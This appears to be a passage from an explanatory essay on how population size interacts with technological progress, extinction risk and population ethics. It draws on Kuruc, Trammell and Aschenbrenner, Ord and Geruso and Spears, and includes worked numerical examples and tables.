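If the threat is a rogue actor, the expected number of person-years doesn't depend on how fast people make discoveries, so λ affects only how good those person-years are. In the example above, if λ is 0.75, productivity in person-year 100,000 is 2 with 100 people but 1.73 with 500. The smaller population is better, because the same number of people live and they have better technology. In the June paper, Kuruc uses this case to show that realistic assumptions can completely overturn the usual view of population, although he finds a rogue actor the least plausible of his extinction scenarios. If collaboration has the stronger effect, the larger population is better.

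That holds if the danger exists from the start. If a rogue actor first needs somebody to invent a weapon, the person-years before the invention follow the rule for lethal inventions. Suppose 100 people take 100,000 person-years to invent the weapon, and another 100,000 person-years pass on average before someone uses it. With λ at 0.75, a population of 500 lives 149,500 person-years before the invention and 100,000 after it, a quarter more than the smaller population's 200,000. The larger population has more lives in total, but each person has worse technology than the person born at the same place in the smaller population's order of births.

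If an asteroid causes the extinction, the larger population is better at every value of λ in the table. If the asteroid comes in year 500, the 500 people have lived five times as many person-years as the 100. Productivity has by then reached 1.58 in the smaller world. In the larger one it is 2.45 if λ is 0.75, and 2.92 if λ is 1. Duplicated work reduces the improvement in living standards, but not the number of extra lives. Even if λ is 0, the larger population has five times as many lives of the same average quality.

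### Forgotten knowledge

The basic model also assumes that nobody forgets anything. If knowledge fades over time, it matters how many years separate a discovery from the people who could use it. A larger population fits the same person-years into fewer years, so less knowledge fades before people can use it.

Kuruc adds a constant rate of forgetting, δ (delta), to the simplest version of the growth model, in which β is 0 and λ is 1. Technology in person-year i is then:

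A(i) = A₀ × e^(θi) × e^(−δt)

The first two terms depend only on the order of births, but the last depends on t, the date at which person-year i takes place. A larger population makes that date earlier.

Suppose that productivity would double over the first 100,000 person-years if nobody forgot anything, and that people forget 0.1 percent of what they know each year. The discoveries of 100 people raise productivity by about 0.07 percent a year, which is less than they lose by forgetting, so their productivity falls from 1 to 0.74 by person-year 100,000. The 500 people discover five times as much each year, and their productivity rises to 1.64 by the same person-year.

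Something similar may have happened in Tasmania, where the stock of technology declined over thousands of years. Jones reports that Kremer saw this as a possible sign of lost knowledge, though probably of limited importance for the world as a whole.

Forgetting brings back the usual reason for wanting more people, which is that everyone can use their ideas. In the extreme case, where knowledge lasts for only one period, everyone depends entirely on the ideas of people alive at the same time, so it is good to have many people alive at once. Kuruc adds that busy economies probably lose less knowledge, because people are less likely to forget ideas they use. Machines, by contrast, wear out faster with heavy use.

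Economists know little about how fast humanity forgets, and most growth models leave forgetting out. To see whether it could outweigh duplication, Kuruc sets λ at 0.75 and compares two rates. A larger population gives each person-year worse technology if people forget 0.1 percent of their knowledge a year, but better technology if they forget 0.3 percent. He considers both rates plausible and thinks anything higher would cancel too much productivity growth. He concludes that we can't tell from current evidence which case holds.

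A short calculation, not in the paper, helps to explain why the answer changes so easily. Starting from the same knowledge, a slightly larger population improves the technology of the next person-years if:

rate of forgetting > (1 − λ) × growth from new discoveries

If λ is 0.75 and new discoveries raise productivity by 1 percent a year, the threshold is 0.25 percent, which lies between Kuruc's two rates.

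The same condition suggests that forgetting eventually outweighs duplication, so the balance Kuruc finds between them may be temporary. If β is above zero, growth from new discoveries slows in a population that has stopped growing, and the threshold falls with it. Eventually people discover only enough to replace what they forget. The rates of discovery and forgetting are then equal, so the condition holds for any λ above zero. This is the settled state that Eden and Kuruc studied in 2023, in which the larger population has higher productivity. At a forgetting rate of 0.1 percent a year, reaching this state would take centuries, but if history is long enough, most people would live after that point.

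Forgetting also leaves a population that shrinks for ever with worse technology than a stable population has in the matching person-years, because its last person-years are spread over a very long time. Jones notes that living standards in the shrinking population would then fall instead of levelling off, though good ways of storing knowledge might prevent this.

Forgetting saves lives if the knowledge is dangerous. Suppose people make a lethal invention once productivity reaches 2, and forget 0.1 percent a year as before. The population of 500 makes the invention in year 281, after about 140,000 person-years. The population of 100 never makes it and survives until something else kills everyone. If an asteroid does so in year 2,000, the smaller population will have lived 200,000 person-years, more than the larger one, though with steadily worse technology.

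### Research done by machines

A λ of zero for human research would be very strange, because it would mean that extra researchers discovered nothing. But machines could keep doing research at the same pace with fewer people, and AI systems already do some research.

Economists have mostly seen this as good news for a shrinking population. In the study of population decline, Jones suggests that AI could help produce ideas well enough for living standards to keep rising as the population falls. His review of growth research, *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones 2022), also raises the longer-term prospect that AI could "augment or even replace people as researchers".

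If machines did all the research, a person at any given place in the order of births would have worse technology in a larger population. Suppose that productivity reaches 2 in year 1,000 regardless of population. A population of 100 has then lived 100,000 person-years. A population of 500 reaches that total in year 200, when productivity is only 1.26. Kuruc remarks that if progress were independent of population, it would be best for as many people as possible to live late in history.

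Waiting is a mistake, however, if the machines are going to make a lethal invention. The date of that invention would no longer depend on the number of people, so extinction would affect the value of a larger population in the same way as an asteroid strike. Twice as many people would live twice as many person-years before extinction, with the same technology on each date.

The effect is smaller if people still do part of the research. Suppose that human and machine research add together, that λ is 1 for the human part, and that machine research stays the same when the population changes.

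| Share of research done by people | Doubling the population multiplies lives before the lethal invention by |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 |
| 50% | 1.33 |
| 10% | 1.82 |
| 0% | 2 |

These multipliers are the same as in the constant-hazard model if we count the machines' share of research as the exogenous share of the risk. This could greatly change estimates of exogenous risk. AI makes up about 60 percent of Ord's estimate of existential risk over the next hundred years. If the timing of an AI catastrophe didn't depend on population, that 60 percent would count as exogenous for this purpose, whereas natural risks make up only about 0.1 percent of his total.

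The assumption that machine research doesn't depend on population is weak. People build the chips and power stations that AI runs on, and they pay for it as customers. If a world with half as many people could support only half as much machine research, the lethal invention would take twice as long to arrive, and total lives would again be the same in both worlds. Machine research would depend less on population if machines came to build and pay for more machines themselves.

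If population size did not affect the date, extinction caused by machine research would be like an asteroid strike for questions about the number of people. It would still be endogenous for Ord's question about the speed of progress, because faster work on AI would bring the lethal invention closer.

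## Can population size change the risk itself?

A larger population develops lethal technologies sooner, but also protective ones, such as vaccines against engineered diseases. If humanity is in a dangerous period that better technology would end, more people could shorten the period and improve the chance of surviving it.

Kuruc cites a related worry about stagnation from William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022). People have invented weapons that could do enormous harm but don't yet have reliable defences against all of them. If research slowed for lack of researchers, humanity might go without those defences for centuries while the risk accumulated.

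A calculation, which isn't in the sources, shows what this argument depends on. Suppose today's population would need 500 years to make enough progress to end the danger, and the risk of extinction until then is 0.1 percent a year. Humanity's chance of surviving the period is 0.999^500, or 61 percent. A population twice as large makes the same progress in 250 years. If its risk is also 0.1 percent a year, its chance of survival is 78 percent.

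But if each person-year carries a fixed risk, the larger population faces a 0.2 percent risk each year. It spends half as long in danger at twice the annual risk, so its chance of survival is again 61 percent.

| Population | Yearly risk | Years in danger | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 0.1% | 500 | 61% |
| Doubled, with the same yearly risk | 0.1% | 250 | 78% |
| Doubled, with half as much risk again | 0.15% | 250 | 69% |
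| Doubled, with twice the risk | 0.2% | 250 | 61% |
| Doubled, with three times the risk | 0.3% | 250 | 47% |

A standoff between existing nuclear arsenals fits the row where the yearly risk stays the same, and rogue individuals fit the row where it doubles. If today's yearly risk of 0.1 percent came equally from both, doubling the population would raise it to 0.15 percent, and the chance of survival would be 69 percent.

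The table also assumes that twice as many people make progress twice as fast. If research returns (λ) are 0.75, the larger population needs 297 years. Its chance of survival is then 74 percent if the yearly risk stays the same, but only 55 percent if the risk doubles, which is lower than the chance for today's population.

### Would richer people buy more safety?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the most detailed case for moving quickly. In the simplest model in their December 2024 paper, the yearly risk of a man-made catastrophe depends only on the level of technology. The cumulative risk, X, is the sum of that yearly risk over all future years, and the chance that no such catastrophe ever happens is e^(−X).

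Faster progress means fewer years at each level of technology, which lowers X unless X is infinite, in which case catastrophe is certain. A temporary burst of progress can't make an infinite X finite, but a permanent speed-up sometimes can. Stopping progress makes catastrophe certain, since even a small constant risk is eventually fatal. Going back to the technology of 1924 wouldn't help for long, because people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and biological hazards of the past century again.

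This model gives no reason to expect that later technology will be safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find one in how people's choices change as they get richer. In their second model, with the constants renamed here:

consumption = A × x

yearly risk = k × A^a × x^b

A is the technology level, and x is the fraction of possible consumption that people enjoy. They give up the rest for safety, either by paying for protection or by banning risky kinds of production. The constants k, a and b are positive, so risk rises with technology if x stays the same. But b is larger than a, so people can always lower the risk by holding consumption constant and putting all the gains from new technology into safety.

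At first, people are poor and value extra consumption highly, so they accept the growing risk and spend nothing on safety. As they get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, and eventually they give up enough consumption to bring the risk down. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall in risk an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar curve for pollution in economics. The risk falls fast enough to give humanity a chance of permanent survival only if each doubling of consumption adds less to wellbeing than the one before. They think the evidence supports this condition.

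In one illustration of the model, the economy grows by 2 percent a year and the yearly risk of a man-made catastrophe is 0.1 percent today. The risk rises for about 25 more years before it starts to fall, and humanity has about a 65 percent chance of avoiding such a catastrophe forever. Jumping ahead by ten years raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

The result depends on governments choosing safety measures as well as a single planner would. But a country that pays for protection against extinction gets only a small part of the benefit, so countries will probably spend too little. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad enough policy could reverse their conclusion.

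Faster progress can also make an otherwise avoidable catastrophe certain if dangerous technology speeds up while safety keeps improving at its old pace. This could be a problem for a larger population if some kinds of safety depend on treaties or institutions that take years to build, however many people are available.

*Summary*, an online digest of a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, reports a further objection to the 2020 version of the model. In that version, the risk comes from consumption, but the worst dangers probably come from technology, and richer people's willingness to consume less might do little to reduce them. In the 2024 version, the risk rises directly with technology, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe this answers Thorstad. But they still assume that people can make themselves safe enough by consuming less, which is plausible for pollution but less certain for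 an engineered pathogen.

### When invention itself is the danger

The risk discussed so far comes from having dangerous technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider transition risk, which comes from developing it. If people invent things twice as fast and this exactly doubles the yearly risk, as in Charles Jones's "Russian roulette" model, the total risk of getting from one level of technology to another stays the same. The total falls if the yearly risk less than doubles and rises if it more than doubles.

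Good policy makes faster progress more likely to be safe, because a higher yearly risk leads people to spend more on safety. This works best when one measure covers many experiments. Testing wastewater for new diseases, for example, protects against every laboratory in the area, whereas each laboratory needs its own protective equipment.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude in the latest version of their paper, from December 2025, that the rate of technological growth with the lowest total risk is usually above zero and "may easily be high". 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), an article on a business blog, quotes their qualification that growth can be too fast for safety if the yearly risk rises more than in proportion to the speed of experiments, although the safest rate is still positive as long as existing technology poses any risk. The article goes much further and tells executives that caution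 belongs "in steering and reinforcement, not in braking". That doesn't follow, because a safest rate above zero could still be lower than the current one. In the 2024 version, the two economists also deny that their results are an argument against regulating risky technology.

### Why Kuruc finds no gain in safety

In the 2024 model, technology grows at a given rate and the risk doesn't depend directly on population, so more people could affect the risk only by speeding up technology, which usually makes humanity safer. An earlier draft of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper, which Aschenbrenner wrote alone in 2019, includes population. In that draft, the yearly risk rises with the world's total consumption and falls with its total spending on safety.

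Aschenbrenner used the draft to test the effect of a larger population. If population grows by 2 percent a year instead of 1 percent for 30 years, humanity's chance of long-term survival rises from 19.3 to 20.8 percent. The risk is higher for centuries, but people sooner become rich enough to care about safety. A temporary baby boom, with 2 percent growth for 40 years and then zero growth for 40 years, leaves the population no larger than it would have been and lowers the chance of survival by about 0.17 percentage points.

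These gains depend on the risk growing only slightly with population. With Aschenbrenner's illustrative values, doubling the population while keeping consumption and safety goods per person the same raises the yearly risk by only about 7 percent. In the simulation, the population also grows by 1 percent a year for about a thousand years after today, a more than 20,000-fold increase that is hard to reconcile with any current projection.

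In the 2023 talk, Kuruc assumes that the risk grows in proportion to population, and gives two formulas. Writing k and φ (phi) for positive constants, they are:

- if technology is dangerous: chance of surviving a year = 1 / (1 + k × N × A^φ)
- if technology is protective: chance of surviving a year = 1 / (1 + k × N × e^(−φA))

N appears in both because a catastrophe needs a bad actor as well as a dangerous technology. Kuruc remarks that if only ten people were alive, it seems unlikely that one of them would engineer a pandemic.

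MacAskill's hope corresponds to the protective formula, in which progress makes each year safer. When the yearly risk is small, it is approximately k × N × e^(−φA). A population of N lives N person-years in a year, so the risk per person-year is about k × e^(−φA). This depends only on technology, which in Kuruc's growth model depends only on how many person-years people have already lived. The larger and smaller populations therefore face the same risk in each successive person-year and have the same chance of reaching any given one, though the smaller population takes longer to get there. Kuruc concludes that "we can't use population to grow us to safety".

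Rising wealth doesn't change this by itself. If people start to pay for safety at a certain level of income, both populations reach that level after the same number of person-years. A larger population has an advantage only if safety is cheaper per person when more people share the cost. If one worldwide system for detecting new diseases protects eight billion people as effectively as it would protect four billion, the larger population can pay half as much per person for it, or pay the same amount per person for a system twice as large. The yearly risk might then grow more slowly than the population.

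In the November 2024 paper, Kuruc includes a case in which better technology lowers the risk and a larger population leads to more lives in total. His examples of such technology are new ideas for preventing nuclear war and cheap ways to remove carbon from the air. The result differs from the talk's because the yearly risk in this case depends only on technology, so reaching safer technology earlier reduces the total risk. Kuruc and the supporters of faster growth therefore disagree more about whether each additional person adds to the danger in the meantime than about whether technology can make people safe.

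### When crowding raises the risk

Many people worry that a large population is itself a danger, because it could damage the climate, soils or ecosystems so badly that civilisation collapses. Kuruc accepts that this could happen but points out that a smaller population might still live fewer lives. For a constant population facing a constant yearly risk:

expected total lives = N / yearly risk

The expected number of person-years is the population divided by the yearly risk, so halving the population raises it only if the risk falls by more than half. A population of eight billion facing a risk of 0.1 percent a year can expect to live 8 trillion person-years. If the population were four billion, the total would depend on the new risk as follows.

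| Yearly risk with four billion people | Expected length of history | Expected total lives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 1,667 years | 6.7 trillion person-years |
| 0.05% | 2,000 years | 8 trillion person-years |
| 0.02% | 5,000 years | 20 trillion person-years |

With a risk of 0.06 percent, the smaller population lasts two-thirds longer but still has fewer lives in total. In economic terms, a smaller population is better only if the elasticity of risk with respect to population is greater than one, meaning that a 1 percent larger population raises the risk by more than 1 percent. Kuruc notes that little is known about this elasticity.

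The relevant elasticity is that of the total risk, including dangers unrelated to crowding. Suppose that, at eight billion people, half of the 0.1 percent risk comes from asteroids and other exogenous dangers, and the other half comes from crowding and rises with the square of population. Four billion people would face a total risk of 0.0625 percent and live 6.4 trillion person-years. Sixteen billion would face 0.25 percent and also live 6.4 trillion. Eight billion is the best size, with 8 trillion person-years, even though doubling the population quadruples the danger from crowding.

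If a population is near an ecological limit, a little more growth could sharply increase the risk. The elasticity would then be well above one, and a smaller population would be better. The elasticity would be much lower for a population far below the limit, so evidence of danger at ten billion people would not show that two billion is better than four.

Lower birth rates are also a slow way to reduce environmental damage. Geruso and Spears explain in *With a Whimper* that population size responds to birth rates only after a long delay, because today's children will be having children of their own for decades. They mention the Biden administration's plan for the United States to reach net-zero carbon emissions by 2050. Changes in birth rates would affect population size too slowly to help much with that target.

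### Using up a fixed stock

Some environmental limits apply to the total amount people ever use. For example, an irreplaceable resource supports the same number of person-years whatever the population size. Kuruc takes this example from Hilary Greaves's *Climate change and optimum population* (2019).

Carbon dioxide works in a similar way, because the eventual warming depends mainly on total emissions over time. Suppose, for illustration, the climate can safely absorb another 1 trillion tonnes and each person emits 5 tonnes a year. The limit is then 200 billion person-years, which eight billion people would reach in 25 years and four billion in 50.

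New technology might end the emissions before they reach the limit, but in Kuruc's growth model this doesn't change how the two populations compare. If clean energy takes another 150 billion person-years to develop, both populations stay below the limit. If it takes 250 billion, both emit the same amount and exceed the limit.

A smaller population would still have some advantages. Slower warming gives people and ecosystems more time to adapt, and if clean energy arrives on a fixed date, a smaller population will have emitted less by then. Renewable resources also limit how many people can live at once, rather than how many can ever live, as a fixed stock does. If fish stocks can feed four billion people every year indefinitely, eight billion people will deplete them, and a smaller population spread over more years can eat more fish in total.

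### When decline is the ending

Humanity could also end without a disaster, if every generation were smaller than the last. In the 2022 study of population decline, Charles Jones called this an "Empty Planet", in which living standards level off while the population shrinks toward zero. Kuruc calls it "voluntary extinction" and argues that economists should worry about it more than about the end of growth.

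Kuruc also shows that steady population decline is equivalent to a constant risk of extinction in its effect on the expected number of lives. If a population of eight billion shrinks by 1 percent a year, its total future person-years are 8 billion divided by 0.01, or 800 billion. If the population instead stays at eight billion but has a 1 percent chance of extinction every year, it lasts 100 years on average, so its expected total is also 800 billion.

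The two futures aren't equally good if technology keeps improving. The shrinking population lives exactly 800 billion person-years, while the steady one might live far fewer or far more. Technology is better in the person-years after the 800 billionth, and only the steady population could reach them. Both populations have the same expected number of lives, but the steady population's lives are better on average.

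If the shrinking population also faces an exogenous risk, the two rates add up. With a decline of 1 percent a year and a yearly risk of 0.1 percent, a population starting at eight billion can expect to live 8 billion divided by 0.011, or about 727 billion person-years. Removing the risk would raise this to 800 billion, while stopping the decline would raise it to 8 trillion.

Endless decline is also an exception to Kuruc's result that population size doesn't matter when a lethal invention ends history. That result requires people to reach the invention eventually. If the invention takes another trillion person-years, a steady population of any size lives all trillion and then dies. The population shrinking by 1 percent a year dies out before it makes the invention, having lived 200 billion fewer person-years.

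### How likely is endless decline?

Geruso and Spears argue that people should take this possibility seriously. They project that if birth rates everywhere settled at the United States' 2020 level of 1.66 children per woman, fewer than 30 billion more people would ever be born. About 120 billion have been born so far, so four-fifths of all human births would already have happened. MacAskill's book illustrates the possible future with stick figures that each stand for ten billion people. He estimates that a full picture would need five million figures, while Geruso and Spears's projection would need only three.

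The exact birth rate makes surprisingly little difference to this total.

| Long-run children per woman | Region with a similar rate in 2023 | Share of all births still to come | Year when births fall below 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | South America | 23% | 2660 |
| 1.66 | United States | 18% | 2445 |
| 1.5 | Europe | 15% | 2345 |
| 1.2 | East Asia | 14% | 2280 |

There were about 140 million births in 2022, and there were last as few as 10 million around 800 BCE.

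Geruso and Spears know of no mechanism that would push birth rates back to two children per woman, though a common reply is that rates will recover before the population gets very small. Among women born since 1950, the average number of children over a lifetime has fallen below 1.9 in 27 countries with reliable records, and it has not risen above two again in any of them. Geruso and Spears also cite the demographers Raftery and Ševčíková, who estimate a 90 percent chance that the world's birth rate will stay too low to maintain the population through to 2300.

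Still, this evidence covers only a few decades in a few dozen countries, and the total of 30 billion births assumes that the decline never ends. Geruso and Spears admit that there is "something silly" about following the projection down to the last couple.

Groups with many children might eventually reverse the decline. Geruso and Spears doubt it, because birth rates are falling in these groups too and many of their children leave them. One simulation they cite found that such a group would need about seven centuries to have a major effect on the world's population. That is too slow to prevent a steep fall, but it might be soon enough to prevent extinction. At 1.66 children per woman, births roughly halve every century after 2345. In seven centuries there would still be over a million births a year, enough for a population of more than 100 million.

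### Could a small population survive?

Geruso and Spears reply that even a temporary decline could do permanent harm, because a small population might not survive a threat that a larger one could withstand. If a disaster left one person in 10,000 alive, a population of eight billion would have 800,000 survivors, but a population of 100 million would have only 10,000, perhaps too scattered to rebuild. A small population might also struggle to maintain a complex economy or to afford protection that costs the same however many people it covers, such as a system for deflecting asteroids.

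If a smaller population faces a higher risk of extinction, fewer people are alive each year and the population can be expected to die out sooner. Suppose that 200 million people face a yearly extinction risk of 0.1 percent, and that halving the population raises the risk to 0.15 percent. The expected total falls from 200 billion person-years to about 67 billion, a loss of two-thirds.

But nobody knows at what size this would start to matter. Humans survived for most of their history in small, scattered groups, so low numbers alone don't make natural extinction likely. A future population of 100 million would also know far more than those groups did, if it could preserve that knowledge. Its new dangers would be the weapons and pathogens left over from a larger world, which it might have too few people to guard.

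If the main danger is a lethal invention and a smaller population can keep itself safe, whether the population stops declining matters more than the size at which it stops. Suppose that each person-year has a one-in-ten-trillion chance of producing that invention. A population of eight billion that falls to one billion and stays there can expect to live another 10 trillion person-years, the same as if it had never declined. If it instead shrinks by 1 percent a year forever, it can expect about 770 billion.

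## Does the result depend on how additional lives are valued?

So far, we have counted every good person-year as making the world better. Much of the case for a larger population rests on that assumption. As Kuruc remarks, once a planner values lives that would not otherwise happen, nearly any model favours larger populations. Philosophers disagree about whether extra lives have that kind of value. Their field is population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes that contain different numbers of people. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, defines three of the main views:

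- The total view adds up the wellbeing of everyone who ever lives.
- The critical-level view subtracts a fixed threshold, c, from each person's wellbeing before adding up.
- The average view divides total wellbeing by the number of people who ever live.

Toby Ord's chapter, *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, mentions another kind of average, which takes the average wellbeing of the people alive at each moment and adds these averages up over time.

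The table applies all four to the toy worlds, where each person lives for one year. In the asteroid case, the asteroid comes in year 500, and a life is worth 1 before the helpful invention and 10 after it. In the other case, the invention is lethal and every life is worth 1. The threshold c is 2.

| View | Asteroid, 100 people | Asteroid, 500 people | Lethal invention, 100 people | Lethal invention, 500 people |
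|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 50,000 | 1,600,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Critical level | −50,000 | 1,100,000 | −100,000 | −100,000 |
| Average over everyone who ever lives | 1 | 6.4 | 1 | 1 |
| Average at each moment, added over time | 500 | 3,200 | 1,000 | 200 |

### A threshold for extra lives

The usual objection to the total view is what Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. For any population with excellent lives, there is some much larger population whose lives are barely worth living and whose total is higher. A threshold above zero avoids this, because lives below it lower the total.

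With a threshold c, the value of an extra person becomes p_exo × (u_I − c). If a lethal invention causes extinction, the two worlds are still equally good, since they contain the same lives and we subtract the same amount from each. If an asteroid causes it, the larger population is better only if the quality of the last lives is above the threshold.

A small increase in population can therefore do harm even where a large one does good. With 200 people, the invention comes just as the asteroid hits, so all 100,000 lives fall below the threshold and the total is −100,000, compared with −50,000 for 100 people. Each person beyond 200 adds 500 lives with the better technology, and the total rises above −50,000 once the population reaches 213.

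Because real lives overlap, the tie under a lethal invention is slightly inexact. Suppose that people normally live for 80 years, and that extinction cuts their lives short halfway through on average. Two billion more people will have been born in a world that ends with eight billion people than in one that ends with four billion, though the total number of person-years is the same. The threshold applies to each life, so these extra lives count against the larger population. But if humanity lives 10 trillion person-years in all, the two billion are less than 2 percent of everyone ever born.

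### Two kinds of average

On the average view, the larger population is better under an asteroid because its extra lives are better than average. Adding a person-year worth u_I to a history of I person-years, with average wellbeing ū, raises the average by about:

(u_I − ū) / I

The average view works like a critical-level view with the threshold set at average welfare. If humanity declined before the end, so that the last lives were worse than average, a larger population would lower the average.

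The stakes are also much smaller on the average view. Tarsney and Thomas (2024) point out that as the number of added people grows, the difference between outcomes almost always becomes astronomically large on views that add up lives, but need not on the average view. For example, doubling a future of 7 quadrillion person-years doubles its value on the total view, but would hardly change the average if living standards levelled off early in that future.

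The result also depends on whose lives count toward the average. Wild animals vastly outnumber people, and Mogensen notes that their lives may be bad on average. If they count, the average could be below zero, and adding even a slightly unhappy human life might raise it.

Valuing each moment by its average gives a very different answer. If a lethal invention causes extinction, the smaller world is five times as good, because it lasts five times as long and having more people alive in a year doesn't make that year more valuable. A larger population then only speeds history up, and Ord's result for faster progress applies in full.

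On some intermediate views, each additional person alive at the same time adds less value than the one before. If the value of a year rose with the square root of population, the smaller world would be worth 10,000 and the larger one about 4,500 when a lethal invention causes extinction. Kuruc's neutrality result therefore holds only if a year with twice as many people living equally good lives is twice as good.

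### If creating a happy life is not a benefit

On person-affecting views, an outcome is better only if it is better for somebody, and creating a happy person does not benefit that person. On a common version, the procreation asymmetry, adding a life that is not worth living makes the world worse, but adding one worth living makes it neither better nor worse.

If additional lives have no value in themselves, a larger population brings no gain when an asteroid causes extinction, because that gain came entirely from extra lives. If we match people by their order of birth, as Kuruc does, those who exist in both the larger and the smaller population are equally well off in each. The larger population is then neither better nor worse, whether an asteroid or technology causes extinction.

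But people already alive will live through the coming decades whatever the size of the next generation, so it makes more sense to compare their lives by date. Suppose a lethal invention is 400 billion person-years away. Eight billion people would reach it in 50 years, and ten billion in 40. With the larger population, somebody who is 20 today would die at 60 instead of 70.

On the total view, the extra two billion people live 80 billion person-years, as many as the other eight billion lose. If creating those two billion lives doesn't count as a benefit, only the loss remains, and the larger population looks worse. If an asteroid causes the extinction instead, the same 20-year-old gains from a larger population, because helpful discoveries come sooner and the date of death stays the same.

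We can extend this comparison to future people by assuming that the same individuals would be born on the same dates in either case. The calculation then excludes the extra person's own life and reduces to Ord's formula for faster progress, p_exo × u_I − u₀. If p_exo were 1 percent, an extra person would do harm unless the last lives were more than 100 times as good as present ones. This assumption is strong because a larger population would change who meets whom and so who is later born. Without it, only people already alive can gain or lose.

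There is a further complication, which the philosopher John Broome discovered and Mogensen explains with small examples. Suppose that one person lives alone with a wellbeing of 5. Compare this with two possible worlds that also contain a second person:

| | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| World 1 | 5 | None |
| World 2 | 5 | 1 |
| World 3 | 4 | 4 |

World 2 only adds a life worth living to World 1, so it isn't worse. World 3 is better than World 2, because the same people have more wellbeing in total and share it equally. World 3 therefore can't be worse than World 1, even though the first person is worse off. This means the added life offsets the first person's loss, even though it doesn't count as a benefit.

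Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy". It can cancel gains as well as losses. If the two people had 6 and 1 instead, that world would still be no better than World 1. It would be worse than a world where both have 5, and that world is no better than World 1 because it only adds a life.

For population size, this means the extra two billion lives might cancel both the harm of an earlier lethal invention and the benefit of earlier discoveries. Someone who accepts the asymmetry may then be unable to call a larger population better or worse under either ending, unless they reject a step in Broome's argument.

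### Is it better for good things to come sooner?

Pure time preference is economists' term for preferring that good things come sooner, for no further reason. A planner with this preference favours the larger population even when an invention causes extinction.

The size of the effect depends on how much the planner discounts the future. These figures are not in Kuruc's papers, and are based on the assumption that each person-year is worth 1 to the person who lives it.

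| Yearly discount | 100 people, extinct in year 1,000 | 500 people, extinct in year 200 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.1% | 63,200 | 90,600 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 43,200 |

Ord's chapter gives several reasons to reject this kind of discounting. It is hard to tell whether people truly prefer to have good things sooner or are just giving in to temptation. People in experiments are roughly indifferent to timing when the benefits go to others, such as their children or future generations. Ord also thinks there are strong moral arguments for treating people equally whenever they live, and most moral philosophers agree.

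In *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, Ord objects that impatience means "robbing tomorrow to pay for today". This is a strong objection to faster progress that shortens history. It is weaker against a larger population in Kuruc's basic model, where the total number of person-years stays the same.

If the rate of invention rises more than proportionally with population, a larger population lives fewer person-years before it makes the lethal invention. With research returns (λ) of 1.25, the 500 people make it after only 66,900 person-years, a third fewer than the smaller world gets. But at a discount of 1 percent a year, their history is worth about 36,900 person-years, against 10,000 for the smaller world, so an impatient planner would still choose the larger population.

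### Sharing the benefits of a discovery

In Kuruc's overlapping histories, the larger population gets the same total benefit from a discovery but shares it equally. If a year of life is worth 1 before the discovery and 2 after it, all 20 billion lives in the larger population are worth 150 each, whereas half the lives in the smaller population are worth 100 each and the other half 200.

Egalitarians, who think it bad in itself for some people to be worse off than others through no fault of their own, would therefore prefer the larger population. Prioritarians, who think a benefit matters more if it goes to someone worse off, would also prefer it. If we represent this by taking the square root of each person's wellbeing, the larger population scores about 1.5 percent higher.

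In the asteroid case, by contrast, equality alone would favour the smaller world. All 50,000 people in the smaller toy world have lives worth 1, so they are perfectly equal. In the larger world, 100,000 people have lives worth 1 and 150,000 have lives worth 10. The smaller world is more equal only because it ends before anyone can become well off. Mogensen describes a similar argument that it would be best for equality if nobody else were ever born. Few egalitarians would think this best overall, because they also care about how well people's lives go.

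### More people alive at the end

In Kuruc's overlapping histories, everyone lives a full 100 years. A real extinction would cut short the lives of everyone alive at the time. In the toy worlds, that would be 500 people in the larger population and 100 in the smaller one. The calculations that follow are not in the sources.

Philosophers usually hold that death harms people to the extent that their lives would have been better without it. If people normally live for 80 years and are on average halfway through their lives, a population of eight billion loses 320 billion years of life to extinction, and a population of four billion loses 160 billion. To measure this loss, Mogensen suggests imagining that the cause of extinction is completely absent, instead of that people narrowly survive it and die soon afterwards.

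A person who dies at 40 and a person who never lives a 40-year life reduce total person-years by the same amount. Many people think the death is worse, though, because it takes something from somebody who already exists. If so, a larger population is worse when a lethal invention causes extinction, because nothing offsets the additional early deaths. Early deaths from ordinary causes don't change the comparison, as long as they are proportional to person-years.

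If an asteroid causes extinction in year 500, permanently increasing the population by one person means one more early death but also 500 more person-years. Few people would think the death outweighs those years.

When the ending is uncertain, the constant-hazard model implies that a permanent addition of one person to the population adds this many person-years in expectation:

p_exo × expected length of history

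In the earlier example with eight billion people, half the risk was exogenous and history lasted 625 years on average, so the gain is about 310 person-years for each additional early death. If the exogenous share is 0.4 percent and the endogenous risk is unchanged, history lasts about 1,245 years and the gain is only 5 person-years. Each additional early death cuts off about 40 years of life. Someone who gives early death even moderate weight as a separate harm could then reasonably prefer the smaller population.

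### What happens after humanity

A larger population that reaches a lethal invention sooner also leaves the planet to other species sooner. In the 2023 talk, Kuruc suggested that some kinds of value might persist or even increase after human extinction, but left the question open. The question arises only if other species survive the invention. They probably would survive an engineered pandemic, since diseases rarely spread between distantly related animals.

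In the toy case, the larger world leaves 800 more years without people, but not necessarily more wildlife over the whole life of the planet. Suppose each person displaces the same number of wild animals and nature recovers as soon as people are gone. The larger world then displaces five times as many animals at a time as the smaller one, but for 200 years instead of 1,000. The total displacement is the same, so Kuruc's cancellation extends to other species.

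The result fails if the damage people do each year isn't proportional to population. A small population that does nearly as much damage each year as a large one would do more in total, because it lasts longer. But if crowding wipes out species that would survive alongside fewer people, the larger population does more harm, because dying out sooner doesn't bring those species back.

More wildlife might not be good either. Many species produce far more young than can survive, and Mogensen reports that some writers conclude from this that most wild animals' lives are not worth living, though others disagree. If the pessimists are right, additional years of wild nature would count against the larger population.

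Ord leaves these effects out. In the online discussion *Existential risk, and an alternative framework*, he explains that his curves measure only the value that people affect through their choices, which makes it natural and much simpler to set the value after extinction at zero. He accepts that a curve that included humanity's effects on all other beings might not stay at zero.

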